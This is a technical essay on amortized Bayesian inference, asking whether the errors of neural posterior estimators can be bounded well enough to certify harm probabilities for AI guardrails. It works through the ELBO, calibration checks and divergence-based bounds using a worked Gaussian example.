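# Can the Errors of Deployed Amortized Bayesian Inference Be Bounded or Certified?

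## Amortized posteriors and the error they leave

In amortized Bayesian inference, a statistician trains a neural network in advance, and the network then returns an approximate answer for each new data set almost instantly, instead of a new computation being run each time. Researchers in astrophysics and neuroscience already use the technique. Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, suggests using it in guardrails, rules that would block an AI system's action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. In all of these uses, the network replaces the exact calculation, so there is no exact answer to compare a given output with.

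### Prior, likelihood, posterior and evidence

A Bayesian analysis concerns an unknown quantity θ, the parameter, and some data x. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over θ that sums up what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability density of the data for each possible value of θ. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of θ in the light of the data:

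p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator is the evidence, the density of the data under the whole model. It is the likelihood averaged over the prior, p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ. It does not depend on θ.

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thrown ball. The parameter is the angle of the throw, the data are the distance covered, and a varying tailwind and an imprecise tape measure add noise. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one but no angle in between, so the posterior has two peaks, and a single best estimate of the angle would miss one of them.

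The phrase "true posterior" means the exact result of Bayes' rule for a given prior, likelihood and data, even if the model doesn't describe the world accurately.

For most models of any size, the true posterior can't be computed exactly, usually because the evidence can't be. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) show this in *Variational Inference* with a model that sorts n data points into K clusters with unknown centres. Any point could belong to any cluster, so the evidence is a sum over Kⁿ possible assignments. With five clusters and a hundred points, the sum has roughly 10⁷⁰ terms. In other problems, the obstacle is the likelihood. A scientist may have a simulator, a program that draws parameters from the prior and then data given those parameters, but no practical way to compute how probable a data set is given the parameters.

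When the likelihood is available, the traditional remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC algorithm takes a random walk through the parameter values and, as the number of steps grows without limit, visits each region in exact proportion to its posterior probability. But it is slow and has to start again for every new data set.

### How a network returns a posterior at once

The term "amortize" comes from accounting, where it means spreading an initial cost over time. Here, the computation used to train the network is spread over the many estimates it later produces. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, give the example of a NASA satellite that takes about 1,000,000 measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. Speed can matter even when there are few observations to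 analyze. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) mentions merging black holes, where analyzing the gravitational waves immediately would let astronomers set up other instruments in time to detect further signals from the same event.

In the most common form of training, the statistician draws a parameter value θ from the prior, runs the simulator to produce data x, stores the pair (θ, x), and repeats this many times. The network takes x as input and outputs a distribution q(θ | x), for instance the mean and variance of a Gaussian. Training adjusts the network so that q gives high density to the θ that generated each x. For the thrown ball, Deistler and colleagues needed only 1,000 simulated throws to train a network that could then produce a posterior for any distance in a single pass. Such a pass generally takes milliseconds.

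To see what this training achieves one needs a measure of the distance between two distributions. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ | x)]

Here E_q is the average over values of θ drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is not symmetric, so the order of p and q matters. Training on simulated pairs minimizes the average of −log q(θ | x), which equals the average of KL(p || q) over the data sets the simulator produces, plus a constant that does not depend on the network. A network can therefore do well on average but badly on some unusual x, and the training loss cannot be used to identify that x.

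Training can also use observed data, without simulated parameters, by minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(q || p). This requires a joint density that can be evaluated, meaning that one can compute prior times likelihood at any chosen θ. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues note that when q cannot match the posterior exactly, minimizing KL(q || p) tends to give approximations that are too narrow and concentrate on one peak of the posterior, while minimizing KL(p || q) tends to give approximations that are too wide. These tendencies apply to a perfectly optimized q. A network trained on too few simulations can err in either direction.

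### The gap that nobody can read off

The divergence KL(q || p) for one query is the inference gap, and a short derivation ties it to the evidence. Bayes' rule, rearranged, holds at every θ; averaging both sides over q changes nothing on the left, which does not contain θ; and adding and subtracting E_q[log q(θ)] splits the right-hand side in two:

log p(x) = log p(θ, x) − log p(θ | x)

log p(x) = E_q[log p(θ, x)] − E_q[log p(θ | x)]

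log p(x) = {E_q[log p(θ, x)] − E_q[log q(θ)]} + KL(q || p)

The quantity in braces is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, and the difference between them is the inference gap.

The ELBO contains only the prior, the likelihood and q, so anyone who can evaluate the joint density can estimate it by drawing from q. This is enough for training, because the log evidence is fixed for given data and raising the ELBO therefore shrinks the gap between them. However, the ELBO alone does not determine the size of that gap. An ELBO of −50 is compatible with a log evidence of −50 and a perfect approximate posterior, or with a log evidence of −40 and a very bad one. Telling these cases apart requires the evidence, and the posterior was approximated because that integral is hard to compute.

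Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) named the inference gap and measured it in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. Variational autoencoders explain each image by a few hidden variables and use a network to infer them. They estimated the log evidence of individual images by slow sampling, with one method using 100 chains of 10,000 intermediate distributions each. They then split the gap into an approximation gap, which remains even for the best q of the chosen form, and an amortization gap, the extra loss from using one network for all images instead of fitting q to each. With a simple Gaussian q, the inference gap was 2.77 nats on handwritten digits, about half of it from amortization. On a harder data set of reduced colour photographs, it was 52.22 nats, of which amortization accounted for 37.47. The real gaps may be somewhat larger, because the log evidence estimate was the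 higher of two lower bounds. The measurement uses up the computing time that amortization is meant to save, so it suits a study of a few hundred images better than a system that answers queries continuously.

### A worked example

A problem with one parameter is small enough to solve by hand. Let the prior for θ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). An instrument measures θ with Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the likelihood is N(θ, 1), and it shows x = 2. Prior times likelihood is then proportional to

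exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(2 − θ)²/2) = exp(−(θ − 1)² − 1)

This is the true posterior, a Gaussian in θ with mean 1 and variance 0.5 (standard deviation about 0.707).

Suppose harm occurs if θ exceeds 2. The harm probability is then the posterior probability that θ > 2. This limit is 1/0.707 = 1.414 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian has about 7.9% of its mass beyond that point.

Suppose a trained network receives x = 2 and returns a Gaussian with the right mean, 1, but a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit now lies two standard deviations above the mean, so the computed harm probability is 2.3%, while the true probability is about three and a half times as high. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow an action that it would have blocked under exact inference.

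The inference gap hardly registers any of this. For two Gaussians with the same mean, where σ_q and σ_p are the standard deviations of q and of the true posterior,

KL(q || p) = log(σ_p/σ_q) + σ_q²/(2σ_p²) − 1/2 = 0.347 + 0.25 − 0.5 ≈ 0.097 nats

The evidence has a closed form here, so we can check the gap directly. Under the model x follows N(0, 2), so the log evidence at x = 2 is −2.2655. The ELBO is −2.3621, and the difference is again 0.097. This gap is small, about the same size as the 0.1 nat within which the upper and lower bounds agreed when Cremer and colleagues tested their estimate of the log evidence on simulated digits.

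This error is entirely what Cremer and colleagues call the amortization gap, since the true posterior is a Gaussian and the network could have returned it. But an approximation can also have the correct centre and too little spread without any fault in the network. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with two correlated parameters approximated by a q that treats them as independent. The q that minimizes KL(q || p) has the right means but variances that are too small. At a correlation of 0.71, it would reduce the variance of each parameter from 0.5 to 0.25, which is the error assumed here.

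### Inference error, Monte Carlo noise and misspecification

The gap between 2.3% and 7.9% is inference error, because the network's posterior differs from the true posterior. A harm probability can also be wrong for two other reasons, neither of which is a difference between q and p.

Monte Carlo noise comes from working with samples. Many networks supply random draws from q instead of a formula, and the user estimates the harm probability as the share of draws above 2. With 1,000 draws, that estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point; with a million, about 0.015 of a point. This noise is easy to quantify and reduce, but a small standard error is easy to mistake for an accurate answer. More draws only bring the estimate closer to 2.3%, the harm probability under q.

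Misspecification means that the model is wrong, so even the true posterior misleads. Suppose that the instrument in the example reads one unit too low and nobody has noticed. Correcting for the bias would give θ a posterior mean of 1.5 and a harm probability of about 24%, but the true posterior for the assumed model still puts that probability at 7.9%. A certificate that the network had no inference error would be valid even though the certified figure was 7.9%. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior can be wrong as well as the account of how the data arise. A prior centred on 0 when it should have been centred on 1 would cause the same error here.

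More data do not correct a wrong model. Kelly and colleagues explain that, under fairly general conditions, the exact posterior of such a model concentrates on a "pseudo-true" value as data accumulate, and its intervals can miss the truth more often than their stated level allows. The pseudo-true value is the parameter whose predicted data distribution is closest to the real one in KL divergence. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) adopts a stricter definition of misspecification, which counts a model as misspecified only if no parameter value reproduces the distribution of the real data. The biased instrument does not meet that definition, because its readings look just like those of a sound instrument measuring a smaller θ. Checks that look for data unlike the simulations would therefore miss the bias.

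Although the two errors are distinct, one can cause the other. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2*, which describes a software library for amortized inference, that an MCMC run that converges returns the posterior of the assumed model, however poor the model. A network given data unlike its training simulations can drift away from that posterior too, and its output may then correspond to no Bayesian update at all. Kelly and colleagues fitted a deliberately wrong model to 100 observations. The model assumed short-range correlation, but the data had fluctuating volatility and no correlation, so the sensible parameter value was zero. A network that returns posteriors directly did well, while a method that used a network to learn the likelihood concentrated its posterior at the edge of the allowed range. They consider such behaviour hard to predict. A good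 validation score doesn't help predict it, because the validation data come from the same simulator as the training data.

MCMC has convergence diagnostics, which at least warn the user when a particular run has gone wrong. Amortized inference has nothing similar, according to *Posterior SBC* (2025), a paper on calibration checks. Nor can the user detect the error from the output alone. If the noise variance had been 1/3 and the reading 4/3, a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 would have been the exact posterior, and 2.3% the correct harm probability. In the original problem, 2.3% is too low by a factor of three and a half, and someone who sees only that number can't tell which case they are in. Any warning therefore has to come from the model, further computation, or assumptions about how the network behaves. Bengio lists the conservative correction of a learned predictor's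 errors among the open problems for guardrails.

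## Bounds, estimates, diagnostics and audits: what each one asserts

Methods for checking an amortized posterior give bounds, estimates of bounds, diagnostics or audits. These four kinds of assurance differ in what they establish about a single query. When a claim holds only with some probability, that probability may refer to the choice of queries, the calibration data or the noise in random draws, depending on the method.

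### Four kinds of assurance

A bound limits the error for the query at hand. A proof that KL(q || p) is at most 0.1 nats for the reading x = 2 holds however badly the network does on other readings. The claim involves no probability, although the proof may depend on assumptions, such as a correct likelihood formula. The ELBO is also a bound, but on the evidence rather than the error.

An estimate of a bound replaces an exact quantity with a sample average, so it can fall on the wrong side of the value being bounded. In the worked example, an ELBO estimate exceeds the log evidence about 18% of the time with 10 draws from q and about 0.6% of the time with 100. The exact ELBO never exceeds it. These probabilities reflect only sampling noise, because the query is fixed and only the draws change. A statistician who can bound the noise can turn the estimate into a bound that holds with, say, 95%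 probability over the draws. This requires an assumption about how large the individual terms can get, and a small sample easily misses rare, very large terms.

A diagnostic is a test that an exact posterior would pass except at a known false-alarm rate, which is a probability over the random cases used in the test. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* treats such checks as hypothesis tests whose null hypothesis is that q equals the true posterior for every parameter value and data set. A failed test is evidence of error, but the paper warns that a pass doesn't make the approximation likely to be valid, and that a p-value is not a distance between q and the true posterior.

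An audit puts an upper bound on the failure rate over a population of queries. The auditor picks queries at random from that population, compares each answer with the true outcome or a trusted posterior, and counts the failures. If 300 queries produce no failures, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass such an audit only 4.9% of the time. The 95% refers to the random choice of queries. The result does not certify the answer to the next query, and it does not apply to queries from a different population.

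Some methods use the sampled cases to correct the system as well as evaluate it. For example, conformal correction resizes credible regions until they contain the truth often enough in a set of calibration cases. Its basic guarantee is an average over both the calibration cases and the next query, so an unlucky calibration set can leave all later regions too small.

### Four ingredients

The kind of assurance that a user can get depends on what is available to compute with.

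| Ingredient | What it makes possible | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluable joint density | Computing the ELBO and importance weights for a given query | The likelihood exists only implicitly, in a simulator's code |
| Simulator | Producing any number of test cases with known parameters | Nobody can write a program for how the data arise |
| Observed true outcomes | Comparing answers with the world, not just with the model | The parameter is unobservable, or the harm has to happen first |
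| Slow reference sampler | Obtaining a nearly exact posterior for selected queries, for instance by MCMC | The likelihood is unavailable, or each run takes too long |

Of these, only true outcomes would show that the instrument in the worked example reads one unit too low, because the other three all depend on the assumed model being correct.

Importance weights also require the density of q, which appears in their denominator. Deistler and colleagues note that diffusion models, which produce posterior draws by gradually removing noise, are flexible but typically take more computation to evaluate this density.

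In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) first test the trained network on simulated data. Then, for each real data set, they measure how far its summary statistics lie from the average of the training data, and accept the network's answer if the distance is below the 95th percentile of the training distances. For data sets beyond that limit, they use importance weighting, then MCMC if that fails. The distance check is a diagnostic that takes almost no computation, but it does not bound the error of an accepted answer, and Li and colleagues point out that a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a better posterior. In the worked example, x = 2 is 1.41 standard deviations from the average reading and the limit would be 1.96, so the workflow would accept the harm probability of 2.3% without any further check on that query.

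### Simulation-based calibration and expected coverage

A user who has only a simulator can still run simulation-based calibration (SBC), which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced in its present form. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a parameter value θ* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ* to produce data x.
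3. Give x to the network and take L draws from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat all this N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network's posteriors are exact, every rank is equally likely, because θ* and the L draws are then L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution given x. This holds even though θ* is drawn from the prior, since drawing θ* from the prior and then x from the simulator gives the same joint distribution as drawing x first and then θ* from the true posterior for that x. Under exact inference, the height of each histogram bar therefore follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability 1/(L + 1), from which Talts and colleagues compute a band that should contain 99% of the bars.

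The shape of the histogram indicates the type of error. Posteriors that are too narrow on average give a U shape, because θ* too often lies above or below most of the draws. Posteriors that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and biased posteriors give a slope. Suppose the network in the worked example gives the right mean, x/2, at every reading but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.707. About 24% of the ranks would then fall in the lowest and highest twentieths of the range, instead of the expected 10%. A run of 1,000 simulations would show this clearly.

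The draws of θ* have to come from the prior, because checking a single chosen value can make exact inference look wrong. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains, Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior. In the worked example, the exact 95% interval is x/2 ± 1.39, which contains θ 99.4% of the time when θ is 0 but only 41% of the time when θ is 3.

Expected coverage is a closely related measure. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, define it as

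E_p(θ, x)[1(θ ∈ Θ_q(1 − α))]

where Θ_q(1 − α) is the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of the mass of q, and the indicator 1(·) equals one if θ lies in that region and zero otherwise. To estimate it, one simulates many cases and counts how often the region contains the parameter that generated the data. The narrow network in the worked example has an expected coverage of 83% at the 95% level. Hermans and colleagues call an estimator conservative if its expected coverage is at least the stated level, and overconfident if it is lower.

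Both measures average over all the data sets that the model generates. Talts and colleagues state that SBC offers no guarantee for any single observation. In one of their examples, they checked INLA, a fast approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence across Kenya. With 1,000 simulated data sets, the histogram stayed within its band, and only a plot of cumulative ranks revealed a slight bias. They judged the approximation good for Kenya, where prevalence is 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, where most samples would contain no cases.

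### A network that returns the prior

Even a network that ignores the data and returns the prior for every x passes SBC. SBC draws θ* from the prior, and the network's L draws also come from the prior, so all L + 1 values are independent draws from the same distribution and every rank is equally likely. The network's expected coverage is also perfect at every level, as Hermans and colleagues acknowledge, so it counts as conservative by their definition.

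In the worked example, harm means that θ exceeds 2, which is two standard deviations above the prior mean, so this network would give a harm probability of 2.3% for every reading. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would never block anything. The true harm probability is 7.9% at x = 2 and 50% at x = 4, but its average over all readings that the model generates is exactly 2.3%, so the network is right on average. The network's 95% interval, from −1.96 to 1.96, contains θ in 95% of all cases but in only 48% of cases where x is 4. Readings of 4 or more occur about once in 430 queries and hardly affect the average. Ranking the harm event, coded as 1 if θ exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, would not reveal the fault either.

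Hermans and colleagues recommend reporting coverage alongside the expected information gain, which is the average of log q(θ | x) − log p(θ) over simulated cases. It measures how much more density the network gives the true parameter than the prior does. It is zero for the network that returns the prior, 0.193 nats for the narrow network and 0.347 nats for exact inference. This ranks the three correctly, but it is still an average over queries, and nobody can tell whether 0.193 is good without knowing the value for exact inference.

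### Test quantities that depend on the data

The basic rank test compares only parameter values. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) instead rank a test quantity f(θ, x) that can also depend on the data. They recommend ranking the likelihood of the data by default, along with the parameters. Since θ* generated x, the data usually have a higher likelihood under θ* than under an unrelated draw from the prior. For the network that returns the prior in the worked example, θ* has the higher likelihood in about 70% of comparisons, compared with 50% under exact inference, so the ranks cluster at the high end.

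Modrák and colleagues tested the idea on a two-dimensional Gaussian with three observations. When the posterior was equal to the prior, checking the likelihood exposed the fault after a handful of simulations, while checks on the individual parameters kept passing. When the posterior left out one of the three observations, detection took about 20 simulations. When it left out one of twenty, the likelihood of the full data set showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly, but choosing that quantity requires already suspecting the fault.

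Modrák and colleagues prove that if the approximation differs from the true posterior, some data-dependent test quantity will fail. The ratio of the true posterior density to the approximate one always does, but computing it requires the true posterior. A finite list of practical quantities can miss errors that cancel. In an example they constructed, the approximate posterior produced too many low ranks when the average observation was positive and too many high ranks otherwise, so the ranks of each parameter were uniform overall. They consider such cases contrived and unlikely to result from an accidental bug. This is less reassuring for a trained network, which could well err in opposite directions in different regions of the data.

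The likelihood is also unavailable to someone who has only a simulator. One alternative is to split the simulated cases by some feature of the data and look at the ranks in each group. When Modrák and colleagues separated data sets with high averages from those with low ones, the ranks for a posterior equal to the prior were strongly non-uniform. Splitting leaves fewer cases in each group, however, and testing many groups produces more false alarms. Li and colleagues rank only the parameters by default and add a plot of the network's estimates against the true parameters. A network that returns the prior gives the same estimate for every data set, which is obvious in such a plot. *Posterior SBC* changes the simulations so that they test the inference conditional on the observed data.

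### Evidence of overconfidence

Hermans and colleagues measured expected coverage on seven problems, ranging from a toy model to gravitational waves from merging black holes. They gave each method between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For the amortized methods, they trained five networks at each budget and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulated cases, at levels from 5% to 95%. Methods that fit one data set at a time had to be rerun for each of 300 test data sets. Evaluating one such method took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with about 200 for an amortized method. The check on an amortized method also assesses the same network that will answer later queries, whereas for the other methods it assesses only the training procedure.

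Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Small simulation budgets tended to make this worse, and large ones did not always eliminate it. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the others. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of a single network, but the average could still be overconfident. The problems had at most three parameters, and the study assumed that the simulator was correct. It did not estimate how common overconfidence is among networks that scientists have tuned carefully for their own problems.

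The study is now five years old and predates the field's use of some current methods, such as diffusion models. Researchers have since developed training methods that reduce overconfidence, but they still don't assume that an individual answer is trustworthy. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues describe amortized inference as having "limited per-dataset reliability" and no known error bounds for data outside the range of the simulations. They also suggest that insufficient training may make posteriors too wide, which they regard as the safer error. The coverage results of Hermans and colleagues give little reason to rely on this, because the amortized methods too tended to become more overconfident with fewer simulations. A plausible explanation is that a flexible network can overfit a small training set.

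*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* includes a small test that trains four methods, one of them a diffusion model, on the same 10,000 simulations of a falling feather. The two unknown parameters are the strength of gravity and the drag on the feather. SBC with 1,000 test cases rejected three methods at the 1% level, including the diffusion model and a network that returns the posterior directly, whose p-value was 0.000033. The method that passed, with a p-value of 0.22, uses a classifier to learn the ratio of likelihood to evidence. A rejection establishes that a posterior is inexact but does not establish that it is overconfident. Although the direct network was rejected, its average log density at the true parameters was 1.55, compared with 0.897 for the classifier, so it was closer to the true posterior in average KL(p || q).

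## From an error in the posterior to an error in a harm probability

A guardrail compares a single number, the harm probability, with a threshold, whereas a divergence such as KL(q || p) measures the error of the whole posterior. If a user knew the exact divergence for a query, they could use standard inequalities to bound the true harm probability.

Let H be the harmful event, Q(H) its probability under the network's posterior q, and P(H) its probability under the true posterior p. In the worked example, H is the event that θ exceeds 2, Q(H) is 2.3%, P(H) is 7.9% and the inference gap is 0.097 nats.

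### Limits from total variation and from the inference gap

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event:

TV(p, q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Since H is one of these events, P(H) is at most Q(H) + TV(p, q). In the worked example, the two posteriors differ most on the event that θ lies within 0.589 of its mean. This event has probability 76.1% under q and 59.5% under p, so TV(p, q) is 0.166 and P(H) is at most 18.9%.

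A user who knows only the inference gap can get a limit from the binary KL divergence, which compares two probabilities a and b of a single event:

kl(a || b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The inequality is kl(Q(H) || P(H)) ≤ KL(q || p). It is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, describe as the fact that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Here the transformation keeps only whether H occurred. For a direct proof, take the part of KL(q || p) that comes from H:

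∫_H q log(q/p) dθ = Q(H) × E_q[−log(p/q) | H]

≥ −Q(H) × log E_q[p/q | H]

= Q(H) × log(Q(H)/P(H))

The second line follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of −log is at least −log of the average. The third line holds because the average of p/q over draws from q that land in H equals P(H)/Q(H). The same argument works outside H, and adding the two parts gives the result.

With Q(H) = 2.3% and a gap of 0.097 nats, solving for P(H) gives a range from about 0.01% to about 15%. This range contains the true value, 7.9%, but also the 5% threshold, so the user can't tell whether the guardrail should block the action.

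This range is the tightest possible if we know only Q(H) and the gap, because Jensen's inequality is exact when p/q is constant inside H and constant outside it. For example, a posterior equal to 6.7 times q above θ = 2 and 0.87 times q below would have the same gap and a harm probability of 15%. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, find a worst case of the same two-level form for the reverse divergence, KL(p || q).

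Pinsker's inequality, TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(q || p)/2), is simpler but looser. It follows from the binary version because kl(a || b) is never less than 2(a − b)². For fixed a, the derivative of the difference kl(a || b) − 2(a − b)² with respect to b is (b − a) × (1/(b(1 − b)) − 4). Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the difference has its minimum at b = a, where it is zero. Applying the binary version and this lower bound to the event whose probabilities under p and q differ most gives Pinsker's inequality. In the worked example, it limits the total variation distance to 0.22 and the harm probability to about 24%.

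Each θ can carry its own probability h(θ) of harm, instead of a sharp limit such as θ > 2 deciding what is harmful. The harm probability is then the average of h over the posterior, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the binary-KL inequality still holds. Their proof adds a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and counts the outcome as harmful when u ≤ h(θ). This turns the average into the probability of an event and leaves the divergence between the two distributions unchanged.

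The argument requires h to stay between 0 and 1. For quantities without an upper limit, such as a financial loss, a small divergence may not bound the error at all. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2020) constructs pairs of distributions with KL(q || p) below 0.9 whose means differ by any chosen number of posterior standard deviations. The paper recommends the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance bounds errors in means and standard deviations, but it is less useful for a threshold event, because moving mass a short distance can carry it over the threshold. In the worked example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.165, and a posterior at that distance from q could have a harm probability of about 35%.

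### Rare harms

Suppose the network outputs a harm probability of 0.1% and the gap is 0.05 nats, about half that of the worked example. The true harm probability could then be as high as 5.35%, more than fifty times the network's value. In this worst case, p is 53.5 times q inside H and 0.947 times q elsewhere. The divergence averages log(q/p) over draws from q, and only one in a thousand of those draws lands in H. The large error inside H changes the divergence by only 0.004 nats, so almost all of the gap comes from the slight error elsewhere.

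As Q(H) approaches zero, the first term of the binary divergence vanishes and the inequality becomes −log(1 − P(H)) ≤ KL(q || p), or

P(H) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(q || p))

The limit cannot fall below this value, however small the reported probability. For small gaps, this floor is roughly equal to the gap in nats. It is 4.9% for a gap of 0.05 nats and 9.2% for the gap in the worked example. Certifying a risk of one in a million would require a gap below about a millionth of a nat.

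Real gaps are often far larger. Cremer and colleagues measured a gap of 2.77 nats on handwritten digits with a simple Gaussian q, which gives a floor of 94%. Huggins and colleagues cite divergences from about 1 to nearly 500 nats in earlier work on variational approximations, and even 1 nat gives a floor of 63%.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies this limit for a broad family of divergences and applies the results to insurance losses. It considers the highest probability that an extreme event can have under any distribution within a fixed divergence of a reference distribution. For some divergences, this worst case shrinks to zero along with the reference probability, while for others it levels off at a positive value. By the paper's criterion, it shrinks to zero for KL(p || q) and levels off for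 KL(q || p).

This difference offers limited reassurance. Training on simulated pairs minimizes an average of KL(p || q), but the limit that KL(p || q) places on the true harm probability falls very slowly as the reported probability falls. If KL(p || q) is 0.05 nats, the true harm probability can be as high as 2.3% when the reported probability is 0.1%, and still 0.64% when it is one in a million. Blanchet and Murthy prove that even a tiny KL(p || q) neighbourhood of a common distribution, such as the exponential, typically contains distributions with infinite mean or variance. They call the resulting worst cases "neither useful nor interesting".

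Smooth distributions can produce errors just as large as a posterior with a jump exactly at the harm limit. That jump may be contrived, and its exact figures may not apply to networks that make smoother errors. Huggins and colleagues compare a standard Gaussian q with a Student's t distribution p, which is also smooth and symmetric but has heavier tails. With two degrees of freedom, KL(q || p) is below 0.12 nats, yet the probability of exceeding 4 is 0.003% under the Gaussian and 2.9% under the t distribution, about 900 times as high.

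The worked example shows the same effect if harm begins at θ = 3 instead of θ = 2, with the posterior and the gap unchanged. The network's harm probability is then 0.003%, while the true posterior gives 0.23%, so the network's value is too low by a factor of 74 instead of 3.5.

### Limits that shrink with the reported probability

For a limit that falls faster, one needs a divergence that puts more weight on places where p is much larger than q. The chi-squared divergence does this by squaring the density ratio:

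χ²(p || q) = E_q[(p/q)²] − 1

To connect it to the harm probability, write P(H) as an average over q and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, where 1_H equals one inside H and zero outside:

P(H) = E_q[(p/q) × 1_H] ≤ √(E_q[(p/q)²] × E_q[1_H²]) = √((1 + χ²(p || q)) × Q(H))

The limit on P(H) goes to zero as the reported probability Q(H) does, because Q(H) is under the square root. If Q(H) falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10. Applying the same step to p/q − 1 gives a sharper version, P(H) ≤ Q(H) + √(χ²(p || q) × Q(H)), which Gerchinovitz and colleagues also derive.

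Neither version limits P(H) in the worked example, because χ²(p || q) is infinite. The ratio p/q is exp((θ − 1)²)/√2, which is 1.9 at θ = 2 and 39 at θ = 3. Its square grows exactly as fast as the density q falls, so the average of the square under q is infinite. If q had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the network's probability of H would be 4.8% and χ²(p || q) would be 0.085. The first version would then limit P(H) to 23% and the sharper one to 11%.

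Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, obtain a family of limits that includes the first version. Rearranged, their inequality for any order α above 1 is

P(H) ≤ (E_q[(p/q)^α])^(1/α) × Q(H)^((α − 1)/α)

Order 2 is the Cauchy-Schwarz result. In the worked example, the average is finite for every order below 2, so these limits can replace the infinite one. For harm beyond θ = 3, order 1.9 gives a limit of 1.1%, compared with 9.2% from the inference gap and a true value of 0.23%. For harm beyond θ = 2, the best order gives about 25%, worse than the 15% from the gap. The higher orders help mainly with rare events. They also require p to have tails not much heavier than those of q, which is an assumption about the unknown posterior.

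As α grows, the exponent on Q(H) approaches 1 and the limit becomes proportional to the reported probability. One can reach this result directly by assuming a cap M on the density ratio. If p ≤ M × q at every point of H, integrating both sides over H gives

P(H) ≤ M × Q(H)

The cap on p/q only has to hold inside H. Suppose the network's posterior in the worked example had been too wide instead of too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its harm probability would be 10.6%. The ratio p/q would peak at 1.13 in the centre but would never exceed 0.91 above θ = 2, so the true harm probability could be at most 9.6%. The original, narrow posterior has no such cap, because p/q grows without limit as θ increases.

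The table gives the upper limit on the true harm probability for three reported values. When two distributions are close, χ² is usually about twice the KL divergence, so the table pairs a χ² of 0.1 with KL divergences of 0.05. The cap of 4 is a separate assumption.

| Known about p and q | Q(H) = 1% | Q(H) = 0.1% | Q(H) = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q \|\| p) = 0.05, using Pinsker's inequality | 16.8% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
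| KL(q \|\| p) = 0.05, using binary KL | 7.81% | 5.35% | 4.88% |
| KL(p \|\| q) = 0.05, using binary KL | 5.51% | 2.29% | 0.64% |
| χ²(p \|\| q) = 0.1, sharper version | 4.16% | 1.10% | 0.032% |
| p/q at most 4 on H | 4% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |

### Additive and multiplicative error

Total variation and Pinsker's inequality limit the additive error, the difference between P(H) and Q(H). If a user knows only that this difference is at most e, the upper limit on the true probability is Q(H) + e, so the user cannot certify a risk below e even if the network's estimate is zero. An error of 1% hardly matters for an event with a probability of 40%, but if the network's estimate is one in a million, the true risk could be about 1%.

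A cap on p/q limits the multiplicative error instead. If the true risk is at most ten times the reported one, then a reported risk of one in a million means the true risk is at most one in 100,000. Atar and colleagues also point out that relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones for rare events.

In the worked example, the reported probability is 2.3% and the threshold is 5%. A user who relies on Pinsker's inequality could allow the action only if the gap were below 0.0015 nats. With the binary-KL inequality, the gap would have to be below 0.0097 nats, which is a tenth of its actual size. With a cap on the density ratio, the user would need p/q to be at most 2.2 wherever θ > 2.

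The cap is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because what matters is the average ratio in the harmful region:

P(H) = Q(H) × E_q[p/q | H]

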